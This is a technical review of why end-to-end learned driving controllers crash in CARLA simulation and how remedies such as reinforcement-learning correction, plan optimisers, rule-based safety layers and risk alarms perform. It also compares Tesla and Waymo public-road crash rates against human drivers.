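Changing the expert produced the largest gain on Longest6 v2, with the network and the amount of data unchanged. Training on the LEAD planner's driving produced a better network than training on the previous expert's, although the two planners score the same on that benchmark.

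Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues describe how the two planners differ in *Supplementary Material for LEAD*. PDM-Lite relies on its forecasts and often brakes late for pedestrians. The LEAD planner stops as soon as enough pixels of a moving pedestrian are visible. It disregards road users and traffic lights outside the cameras' view. When turning across traffic, it doubles the length, width and height of the boxes around potentially conflicting vehicles, so it can keep its distance without knowing their exact speeds. It stops fully for emergency vehicles, while PDM-Lite often slows only a little.

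The LEAD planner also drives more slowly in rain, fog and darkness, along rows of parked cars, and at junctions with a poor view. Together, these reductions lower its speed by at most 1.75 metres per second, for example from 30 km/h to 23.7 km/h. A network that imitates a slower driver will probably crash less often, whether or not the driver had hidden information. The 11.5-point gain comes from all the changes together, so it shows that the expert's behaviour matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the problem was hidden information.

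The new expert added only 1.4 points on Bench2Drive. Compounded over ten scenarios, as in the earlier calculation, that would be about 3 points on Longest6 v2, far less than the actual gain. The new expert must have helped mostly with something Bench2Drive rarely tests, perhaps the ordinary traffic between hazards.

### Steering for the next target point

The other two changes concern the target points that mark the car's route. These points lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. When Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lane, TransFuser and a similar controller planned a path towards the nearest target point. This behaviour is called target point bias.

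The expert in the recordings always drives through the target points, so heading for the next one often brings a drifting car back to the middle of the lane. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of TransFuser with target points and another with only commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". The version with target points completed 84% of the average route and never strayed from it. The version with only commands completed 56% and left its route 0.86 times per kilometre. Target points partly protect CARLA controllers from the compounding errors that theory predicts, provided the map puts the points in the right place.

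The habit becomes dangerous when the straight line to the target point isn't a safe path. If the point is around a corner, the car may cut across the opposite lane, as TransFuser and TCP did in night-time examples. If it is in the next lane, the car may steer sharply towards it despite the traffic in between.

Jaeger and colleagues attributed the bias to the way TransFuser averaged its road features into a single summary, which loses information about where things are. Replacing the averaging with attention cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated camera positions then cut them to 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues found that the bias persisted in TransFuser++, which includes both changes.

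Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to a small gated recurrent unit at the end of the network, which adjusted the planned path to fit the target point after the network had finished combining the path with information about the road. The target speed didn't depend on the target point, so the car could turn sharply towards a point without slowing down. They removed the unit and supplied the target point alongside the road features instead, and the Longest6 v2 score rose from 34.1 to 40.7. Much of the gain came from routes on which a distant target point, or one behind the car in a roundabout, had produced an unusable path.

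The last change gave the network the previous, current and next target points, so that it could tell a lane change from a bend. The gain on Longest6 v2 was 1.4 points, which is within the spread between networks and could be chance. The gain of 2 points on Bench2Drive is clearer.

Most kinds of infraction became less frequent over the three changes, but the car left its route more often because it no longer swung back to the target points as strongly. The controller scored 42.1, still far below the planner it imitates. TransFuser v6 narrowed the gap with more data, a larger network and more sensors. With the smaller network, adding LiDAR to the cameras raised the Bench2Drive success rate from 79.5% to 85.6%, which removed about three in ten failures. Perception therefore causes some of the crashes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors, but their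 experiments don't test this.

### Which causes have the best evidence

The table lists the causes from best to least supported.

| Cause | Most direct evidence | Seen outside CARLA? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | Removing the cones or sign made a controller fail every run | Yes, but with different cues |
| Mismatch between expert and student | Changing only the expert added 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 | No |
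| Target point bias | Changing how the target point enters the network added 6.7 points | A similar dependence on the route |
| Limited perception | Adding LiDAR removed about three in ten failures | Not tested in these experiments |
| Missing fallback behaviour | All four strong controllers failed at walls across the road | No |
| Expert manoeuvres that are too uniform or too tight | Edited scenes and observed crashes with PlanT 2.0 | No |

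Shortcut learning comes first because the experiments change the suspected cue directly and the effect appears in several networks. But these experiments mostly explain crashes with unfamiliar hazards. Bench2Drive tests the kinds of hazard that controllers train on, so a missing cue such as a cone can't explain the failures there. Target point bias and the mismatch between expert and student better explain those failures, since reducing them raised scores on the standard tests.

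The cues were different in simulators rebuilt from real drives. WA-JEPA relied on the car's past motion, and the retrained openpilot network relied on the navigation route, a reliance that resembles target point bias. The heading-correction experiment by Gao and colleagues is still the best evidence about causes outside CARLA.

Most of the CARLA experiments come from one research group in Tübingen. TransFuser++, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 all learned from the planner PDM-Lite, so some of their shared failures could come from how that planner drives. HiP-AD learned from Think2Drive and failed at the same walls and unfamiliar obstacles, so PDM-Lite can't be the only cause of these failures.

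Some of these problems may be less severe for networks trained on human driving. A human driver can't see through a parked lorry, and real streets contain far more kinds of obstacle than CARLA does. But drivers can see things that a car's cameras miss, and they rarely demonstrate what to do after a crash. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings about experts apply to human demonstrations.

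## How far new training methods and added safety layers reduce crashes

Developers can try to remove these failures by changing how the network learns or by adding software around an unchanged network. Both help in simulation, but by very different amounts. One of the largest published gains comes partly from results on routes the developers had worked on.

### Correcting a pretrained plan by trial and error

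Reinforcement learning penalises collisions directly, but learning to drive from camera images this way takes a huge number of attempts. *CLEAR* makes the task smaller by starting with a controller similar to SimLingo, already trained by imitation, and training a small added network to correct the controller's plans.

The pretrained controller outputs a path and a speed. The system reads off the path's sideways offset $\hat y_i$ at four fixed distances ahead and calculates a target speed $\hat v$. The added network receives these five numbers together with the controller's internal features, and outputs a correction for each:

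$$y_i=\text{clip}(\hat y_i+\Delta y_i),\qquad v=\text{clip}(\hat v+\Delta v)$$

Here "clip" keeps each result within set limits. An ordinary control program then carries out the corrected plan. The parts that process images and language stay frozen, so training can change how the car responds to a scene but not which image features the controller extracts.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and limits how far the policy can change in one update. The reward grows with progress along the route, and a collision or red-light violation brings a penalty and ends the attempt. The Qualcomm researchers ran 64 copies of CARLA for about six days and collected 100 million samples.

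| Version on Longest6 v2 | Success rate | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0% | 18.4 | 21.2% |
| With corrections to the plan | 25.0% | 39.9 | 47.2% |
| With direct control of steering and pedals | 19.4% | 33.9 | 39.2% |

A 25% success rate means 9 clean routes out of 36. Those nine account for 25 points of the driving score, so the other 27 routes averaged about 20. TransFuser v6 scored 62 on this benchmark after imitation learning alone, but it doesn't appear in the paper's comparison.

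The size of the gain is also uncertain. *CLEAR* reports a driving score of 13.1 and a route completion of 20% for SimLingo, while Huang and colleagues report 22 and 70% on the same benchmark. The large gap in route completion suggests that the two evaluations used different settings. If so, the comparison between 39.9 and 62 is only approximate.

The improvement almost disappears on Bench2Drive. The version built on SimLingo's own language model succeeded on 68.2% of routes, compared with 67.3% for SimLingo, a difference of two routes. It got better at giving way (from 53% to 69%) and worse at obeying traffic signs (from 83% to 68%).

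The driving score rose with more training samples. With 10 million samples it was 12.7, lower than before reinforcement learning started. It reached 25.3 with 40 million and 39.9 with 100 million. The researchers enlarged the training batches at the same time, so the extra samples may not account for all of the improvement.

### Practising with true positions

Reinforcement learning takes far less compute when the simulator supplies the true positions of objects without rendering images. GIGAFLOW is a policy trained this way through self-play, with no human demonstrations. Copies of the policy also drive other cars, so the traffic reacts and improves along with it.

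*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a similar policy called DriveRL. DriveRL trained for about 21 hours in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. If every attempt ran its full 22 seconds, the policy made 52 billion decisions over about 330 years of simulated driving. That is roughly 500 times as many samples as Qualcomm's camera-based system collected in six days.

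The report compares such policies on nuPlan, in 15-second closed-loop scenarios based on real recordings. The score combines safety, progress, compliance with traffic rules and comfort. Every planner in the table below receives true positions, and the surrounding cars react to it.

| Planner | Standard scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human drive | 80.3 | 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 92.1 | 75.2 |
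| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | – |
| DriveRL | 94.3 | 89.2 |

The replay scores poorly because it can't respond when the other cars behave differently from the recording. DriveRL beats the rule-based planner slightly on standard scenarios and by a wide margin on hard ones, so practice seems to help most where simple rules fail.

DriveRL normally controls only one car. Adding self-play made little difference on nuPlan. The Xiaomi team attributes this to the benchmark's traffic, which follows a simple car-following formula. The team still uses self-play for the version it deploys on real roads.

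A car has no access to the true positions of objects, so a second network, DriveZero, was trained to drive from four cameras. Each recorded frame contains both images and object positions. DriveRL plans from the positions, and DriveZero learns to produce the same plan from the images. On the first version of NAVSIM, where each plan covers four seconds, the drop in performance from using cameras is measurable.

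| Driver | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL, true positions | 99.8 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| DriveZero, cameras | 99.0 | 99.2 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero with added simulated scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

DriveRL falls 0.2 points short of a perfect collision score, and DriveZero falls 1.0 point short. DriveZero reports that its best camera version surpasses the human driver, but that version's higher total comes from making more progress. It collides and leaves the road more often than the human did.

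DriveZero's student model also learns only from recorded frames and never drives during training. Its teacher practised recovering from mistakes, but the student sees only images from places where a human drove, so its errors can still compound, as in other imitation learning. It scored 46.6 out of 100 in closed-loop tests on HUGSIM, where it had not been trained. Some of the lost points are due to HUGSIM's attacking cars, which make a perfect score unrealistic.

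In Gigapixel, a rival system, the teacher labels positions that the camera-based student reaches by itself, as in DAgger. Gigapixel scored 50.1 on the hard set of the second NAVSIM version, compared with 51.5 for DriveZero without the added scenes. These scores are little evidence of which method drives better, because a car's errors never build up in NAVSIM.

### How much more data would be needed

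Errors of trained networks often fall roughly as a power of the amount of data $N$:

$$F(N)=k\,N^{-\alpha}$$

If failures fall in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded drives, halving them takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data. For a network able to copy its expert exactly, the bound by Foster, Block and Misra has an exponent of 1, so doubling the number of drives halves the bound. With an exponent of 0.5, halving takes 4 times the data, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times.

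The two camera versions of DriveZero allow a rough estimate of the exponent in practice. The first trained on about 100,000 real scenes, and the second added 237,000 simulated ones, for 3.37 times as many in total. The shortfall in the collision score fell from 1.0 to 0.8, which gives

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(1.0/0.8)}{\ln 3.37}\approx 0.184,\qquad 2^{1/0.184}\approx 43$$

At that rate, halving the collisions would take about 43 times as much data. But from rounding in the published scores alone, the factor could be anywhere from 12 to 1,900, and two measurements can't show that a power law holds. The added scenes also differed in kind from the original ones, and closed-loop driving may not improve at the same rate as four-second plans.

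The choice of added training data also matters. The openpilot network drove turns better after training on its own mistakes. But when Koran and colleagues trained TransFuser++ further on a collection that included 1,044 crash clips, it did not improve, and its collision rate in Town 13 went from 1.65 to 1.73 per kilometre.

### Recalculating the plan before the car follows it

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, describe a plan optimiser called CLRE. It leaves the driving network unchanged and adjusts its three-second plan in four steps:

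1. The network, VAD in the main test, supplies a plan and predicts where other road users will go.
2. The optimiser searches for a sequence of speeds and turns that stays near the plan, makes progress, and keeps away from the predicted road users. It repeats the search from eight starting guesses, which include braking and swerving.
3. A separate check places a box around the car and around each road user at every step. It rejects any candidate that comes within 5 centimetres of a predicted box.
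4. The car follows the best remaining candidate.

If no candidate passes, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed. This backup plan doesn't brake, so the car relies on a further layer that uses a forward-facing radar. When the car is closing on something at distance $d$, the layer limits its speed $v$ so that

$$0.4\,v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 4}\le d-2$$

in metres and seconds. The formula allows 0.4 seconds to react, braking at 4 metres per second squared, and a gap of 2 metres. For an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the limit is 10.5 metres per second, or 38 km/h.

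| 220 Bench2Drive routes | VAD alone | VAD with CLRE |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| Driving score | 42.3 | 55.9 |
| Route completion | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Collisions | 117 | 97 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 8.19 | 5.62 |

Adding CLRE to VAD, a learned controller, reduced collisions by 17% in total and by 31% per kilometre. The per-kilometre drop was larger because VAD often stalled on its own and drove farther with CLRE. More than 70% of routes still failed. VAD is a weak controller, so we can't infer from these results how much a stronger one would gain. A test with DriveTransformer, another learned controller, covered only 11 routes. Collisions fell from 20 to 5, but route completion also fell, from 85% to 71%, and only one route was clean both with and without CLRE.

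The researchers also removed one part at a time on 36 routes.

| Version | Collisions | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10 | 22 |
| Without the box check | 17 | 20 |
| Without the radar and braking layer | 16 | 22 |
| Without the reward for progress | 2 | 15 |

The last row shows how easily a safety layer can replace one failure with another. A car that hesitates completes fewer routes but avoids many of the hazards, so rewarding progress increases both route completion and collisions.

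CLRE isn't fast enough for a real car yet. VAD and the optimiser together take about 232 milliseconds to compute each control step, which covers only 50 milliseconds of simulated time. CARLA pauses until they finish, but real traffic would keep moving.

### Sharing control with hand-built driving skills

ROSE-Drive, whose high Bench2Drive scores appeared above, goes further by taking over some of the driving. Huang and colleagues combine a frozen driving network with four families of programmed skills, for handling traffic, passing obstacles, obeying rules and following the route. Every quarter of a second, a small vision-language model receives recent images and proposes tasks such as a merge. A skill can then control the speed while the network keeps steering. A safety filter checks the combined command and can brake.

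When a skill finishes its task, the system lets the network drive on trial for up to two seconds. If the car moves forward or there is a good reason to wait, the skill gives up control. Otherwise, the skill can take over again.

The researchers adapted the system to some of the routes on which they scored it, though they left the network's weights unchanged. They had AI coding agents study records of its drives, rewrite the skills and the rules that coordinate them, and test the result. The published totals combine the routes used for this work with routes held out from it. The success rates for the driving network AutoMoT on each group of routes are as follows.

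| Routes | Number | AutoMoT alone | With ROSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, old routes, used in development | 82 | 45.1% | 91.5% |
| Bench2Drive, old routes, held out | 138 | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Bench2Drive, new routes, used in development | 60 | 48.3% | 88.3% |
| Bench2Drive, new routes, held out | 160 | 73.1% | 95.0% |
| Fail2Drive, used in development | 68 | 54.4% | 77.9% |
| Fail2Drive, held out | 132 | 68.9% | 94.7% |

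On the old Bench2Drive routes, the whole net gain came from routes used in development. This is less bad than it looks, because the researchers had picked many of those routes for AutoMoT's failures on them, so the held-out routes had only nine failures left to fix. On Fail2Drive, the adaptation defeats part of the benchmark's purpose, because the benchmark's rules forbid training on its altered hazards.

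The best evidence comes from versions that the researchers froze before working on a benchmark. On the new Bench2Drive routes, one of these versions raised AutoMoT's success rate from 66.4% to 88.6%, though the 44 types of scenario were familiar. On Fail2Drive, a later frozen version raised it from 64% to 82%. The researchers never used Longest6 v2 for development, and the driving score there rose from 25 to 52. The improvement is real, but the headline success rate of 92.7% overstates how well the system performs on routes it hasn't been tuned for.

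### Alarms read from inside the network

A less intrusive layer tries to predict that the controller is about to fail. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, read the warning from features the driving network has already computed. The network holds one list of numbers for each nearby road user, each part of the map and each element of its own plan. The alarm multiplies every list by a set of learned weights to get a risk value $\ell_n$, then combines all $N$ values:

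$$r=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{\ell_n}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Because of the exponential, one very dangerous element can trigger the alarm even if everything else looks harmless. The alarm is trained to predict any collision, traffic-rule violation or departure from the route in the next two seconds.

On the original test routes, the researchers set the threshold so that the alarm sounded in 5% of frames when no failure was coming. It then caught 50% to 73% of failures, depending on the controller, with an average warning of 0.70 to 1.23 seconds. Fixing the threshold beforehand and testing on new routes is more realistic.

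| New routes | Controller | False-alarm frames | Failures caught | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | DriveTransformer | 6.4% | 72% | 1.16 s |
| Bench2Drive | UniAD | 5.5% | 72% | 1.18 s |
| Bench2Drive | VAD | 2.7% | 69% | 1.07 s |
| 20 longer routes | DriveTransformer | 2.9% | 68% | 1.08 s |
| 20 longer routes | UniAD | 5.6% | 50% | 0.73 s |
| 20 longer routes | VAD | 2.8% | 65% | 1.16 s |

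These averages count a missed failure as zero seconds of warning. When the alarm did sound in time, it gave about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, which could be just enough for automatic braking at 50 km/h. A car that starts braking after half a second and slows at 8 metres per second squared needs 19 metres to stop, the distance it would travel in 1.4 seconds without braking. A human who took 1.5 seconds to respond would need 2.4 seconds of warning.

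False alarms are the bigger obstacle. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent of frames amounts to three seconds in every minute. If a controller failed once every 10,000 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour, the alarm would sound for about 17 hours per failure. The rate might be lower on quiet roads than on these hazard-filled routes, but it would have to fall by orders of magnitude before a car could brake at every alarm.

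Liang and colleagues did not let the alarm influence the driving. Doing so is of limited use if the controller hasn't learned how to respond to a warning. Koran and colleagues tried something similar by feeding a separate collision-risk score into TransFuser++ and retraining it briefly. In Town 13, collisions fell only from 1.647 to 1.609 per kilometre, and the driving score rose from 4.44 to 5.07. An earlier version with a noisier risk score increased collisions to 1.871 per kilometre.

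### Failures removed and failures left

Success rates allow only a rough comparison of these remedies because the controllers and routes differ. The ROSE-Drive rows use only versions frozen before work began on the relevant benchmark.

| Remedy | Controller and test | Routes failed before | Routes failed after | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | SimLingo, Bench2Drive | 32.7% | 31.8% | 3% |
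| CLEAR | Its own pretrained controller, Longest6 v2 | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| CLRE | VAD, Bench2Drive | 79.1% | 71.4% | 10% |
| ROSE-Drive | AutoMoT, new Bench2Drive routes | 33.6% | 11.4% | 66% |
| ROSE-Drive | SimLingo, new Bench2Drive routes | 29.5% | 16.8% | 43% |
| ROSE-Drive | AutoMoT, Fail2Drive | 36.0% | 18.0% | 50% |

Better imitation has done about as well as the best of these methods. TransFuser v6 had about 60% fewer failures than TransFuser++ on the old Bench2Drive routes, due to the combined effect of a newer expert, data, sensors and network. Even at the lowest failure rate in the table, 11.4% per hazard, a system would complete only about 30% of ten-hazard routes without a failure if the hazards were independent.

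### Should a rule-based layer have the last word?

A rule based on physics works in any situation where its inputs are correct, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. One example is the following-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules published in 2017. ROSE-Drive uses it before handing control back to the network:

$$\delta=\frac{v_r+u}{2}\,\rho+\frac{u^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},\qquad u=v_r+a\rho$$

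Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $u$ is the rear car's speed when it starts to brake. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at $b_f$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for a reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_r$. With ROSE-Drive's settings ($\rho=0.6$ seconds, $a=2$, $b_r=4$ and $b_f=6$ metres per second squared), two cars travelling at 15 metres per second need a gap of 23.4 metres, which engineers can verify without training a model.

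On a real car, the inputs can be wrong. If the perception system overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, the same formula gives a minimum gap of 18.1 metres, which is more than 5 metres too short. The safety layer also often shares a perception system with the network it checks, so both can miss the same hazards. Suppose the network misses 1% of hazards and the layer misses 10%. Both will miss 0.1% of hazards if their errors are independent, but 1% if the layer misses everything the network misses.

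ROSE-Drive's safety filter relies largely on perception from TransFuser++, and AutoMoT also drives from TransFuser++ features. Huang and colleagues compared several versions of the system on 62 routes, running each route once. Many of the routes were chosen because AutoMoT does badly on them.

| Version | Clean routes out of 62 |
|---|---|
| AutoMoT alone | 39 |
| AutoMoT with added perception and the safety filter | 41 |
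| Rule-based planner in place of AutoMoT, with the skills | 27 |
| Skills take over the whole car when active | 41 |
| Skills hand back control immediately | 55 |
| Complete system | 60 |

The filter alone raised the number of successful routes by two, and 17 collisions with vehicles remained. Most of the benefit came from skills that planned a better manoeuvre early enough, which a last-moment check can't do.

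CLRE's box check depends on VAD's own predictions in the same way. Hu and colleagues tried requiring clearance from every movement that VAD predicted with at least 10% probability, instead of only the most likely one. This stricter rule protects against more prediction errors, but it raised the share of moments with no acceptable plan from 11.2% to 22.6%.

The case for a safety layer is much stronger when the layer has a separate sensor. CLRE's radar doesn't rely on VAD's predictions, and removing the layer that contains it raised collisions from 10 to 16 without changing the number of completed routes. That layer also changes how the car brakes, so the radar may not account for the whole effect. Checking raw LiDAR points could help in a similar way, and might have caught the obstacle that TransFuser++ missed in Fail2Drive.

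Two controllers can conflict even when each behaves sensibly on its own. In one merge, a ROSE-Drive skill had accelerated the car to 10.9 metres per second to join traffic. AutoMoT's configured maximum was 9.7 metres per second, so it commanded full braking, and an immediate handover would have stopped the car in front of the vehicles following it. The skill kept control until AutoMoT was ready to take over. In the 62-route comparison, the version that handed back control immediately had four collisions with vehicles, and the complete system had none.

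## Crash rates of learned driving systems on public roads

On public roads, a controller is exposed to hazards at their real frequency, which no simulator can guarantee. But road crash counts reflect the whole system, including people, maps and extra sensors as well as the neural network. Most of the usable figures come from Tesla and Waymo.

### How end-to-end the deployed systems are

Tesla sells a driving system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier written to win approval in Europe, describes the core of FSD as an end-to-end neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Eight cameras observe the road, satellite positioning and motion sensors help locate the car, and a cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Tesla counts how often automatic emergency braking triggers while FSD is driving, so emergency braking still works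 alongside the network. Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of FSD.

Alphabet's Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Its cars use cameras, LiDAR and radar, and drive only on previously mapped urban roads, according to Quartz (2026). A car can request information from remote staff in confusing situations. Waymo's software relies heavily on neural networks, but its safety reports don't establish that a single network turns sensor data into a plan. Its crash record is therefore evidence about a learned system supplemented by LiDAR, radar, maps and remote staff, which may not be an end-to-end controller.

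The British developer Wayve and the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi also build end-to-end controllers, and Xiaomi deploys a version of its DriveRL policy on real roads. The crash reports used below cover only US roads, so they can't provide crash rates for Britain or China.

### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. They don't have to report how far their cars drove, so the crash count is usually better documented than the mileage.

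Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. They had 14 reported crashes by January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, put the fleet's mileage at roughly 800,000 through February. That is one crash per 57,000 miles. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a count of 14 has a 95% Poisson interval of 7.65 to 23.5, which gives

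$$\frac{800{,}000}{23.5}\approx 34{,}000 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{800{,}000}{7.65}\approx 105{,}000 \text{ miles per crash}$$

The mileage runs slightly later than the crash count, so the true rate was probably a little worse.

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article, uses NHTSA's files to count 43 robotaxi crashes through September. Of these, 24 involved cars without a monitor, which had driven nearly 2 million miles.

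| Tesla robotaxis | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also growing. Without monthly mileage, those counts don't show whether the fleet is getting less safe, as Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, believes. The same applies to the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, which had eight crashes in the two months after its launch (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

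### How often human drivers crash

*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) compares an early robotaxi figure of one crash per 55,000 miles with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison puts the robotaxi crash rate at almost ten times the human rate, which is misleading.

The human figure is based on the number of crashes, whereas a fleet's figure is based on how many of its own vehicles crash. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash per 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 304,000 miles, and only the second figure is comparable with a fleet's.

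The other problem is that companies report bumps that a human driver would never mention. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, read 736 reports of crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. People usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes go unreported. For automated cars, even scraping the underside on a car park ramp counted as a crash until NHTSA changed its rules in 2025.

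If that 22% share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would count, or one per 380,000 miles. If all 24 counted, the rate would be one per 83,000. The true share is probably above 22%, because Tesla filed its reports under the newer, narrower rules. The average US driver has one crashed vehicle per 304,000 miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate could be anywhere from slightly lower to nearly four times as high, even before allowing for chance. That average also includes motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile than on city streets, so it is a demanding comparison for a taxi service.

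Injury counts depend less on who files a report. Motorhead mentions one injury crash involving Tesla's driverless cars, which put someone in hospital. If it was the only one, the rate is 0.5 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 2.8. Waymo's estimate for human drivers on the Austin streets it serves is 3.25. Tesla's whole interval is below that, but one more injury crash would raise its upper limit to 3.6. Tesla's robotaxis also operate in Dallas and Houston, where the human rate may be different.

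### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and has far more data than Tesla's robotaxis. Waymo publishes the following comparison, which counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
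| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If chance is the only source of error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

Waymo builds the benchmark in several steps:

1. It takes police records and mileage for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways.
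2. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.
3. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. It makes no such adjustment for airbags or serious injuries.

The size of the reduction varies considerably by city. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 71% reduction in Phoenix therefore mostly reflects the difference in benchmarks, and an error in a benchmark would directly affect the estimated reduction.

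IIHS provides a partly independent check, using Waymo's mileage but its own selection of crashes and its own data on human drivers. In about 50 million miles through 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes of the kind people report to the police, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and an increase of 4% in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts probably raises its San Francisco benchmark.

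Waymo's human benchmark also looks high next to IIHS's figures, which imply that human drivers have about 4 police-reportable crashes of all kinds per million miles. The benchmark is 3.77 per million miles for injury crashes alone, although most crashes injure nobody. The correction for unreported injuries, the weighting and the different mix of cities and roads may explain this. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be 64% below the human rate. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to have no advantage.

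Waymo's researchers have also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to 56.7 million miles. The study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Peer review makes a basic mistake in the method less likely, but the researchers work for Waymo, which also supplies the mileage data.

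### Fault, and which humans to compare with

Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions. It had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected for human drivers. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404. Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was the one hit from behind.

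Insurance claims come closest to measuring fault, because a successful claim generally requires some legal responsibility. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering more than 25 million miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only drivers of recent car models, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains very little of the difference.

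Whether a robotaxi should be compared with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, depends partly on whom it replaces. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a Hunter College analysis put Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison group, but Waymo's crashes happened in other cities, where streets, speeds and reporting differ from New York's. By Waymo's definition there were only about three serious crashes, and a ratio of 1.5 based on so few could easily be due to chance. The Hunter College researchers may have counted more crashes under a different definition.

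No published benchmark removes all the differences between Waymo's driving and human driving. Human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and crashes are more frequent late at night. Its cars also drive empty between passengers, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars can therefore explain only part of the reduction in injury crashes.

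### Tesla's supervised system

FSD has driven much further than any robotaxi. In November 2025, Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles in North America, or one per 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Electrek gives a later figure of one per 5.3 million. With so many collisions, chance could shift the rate by only about 7%, so the main question is whether the comparison is fair.

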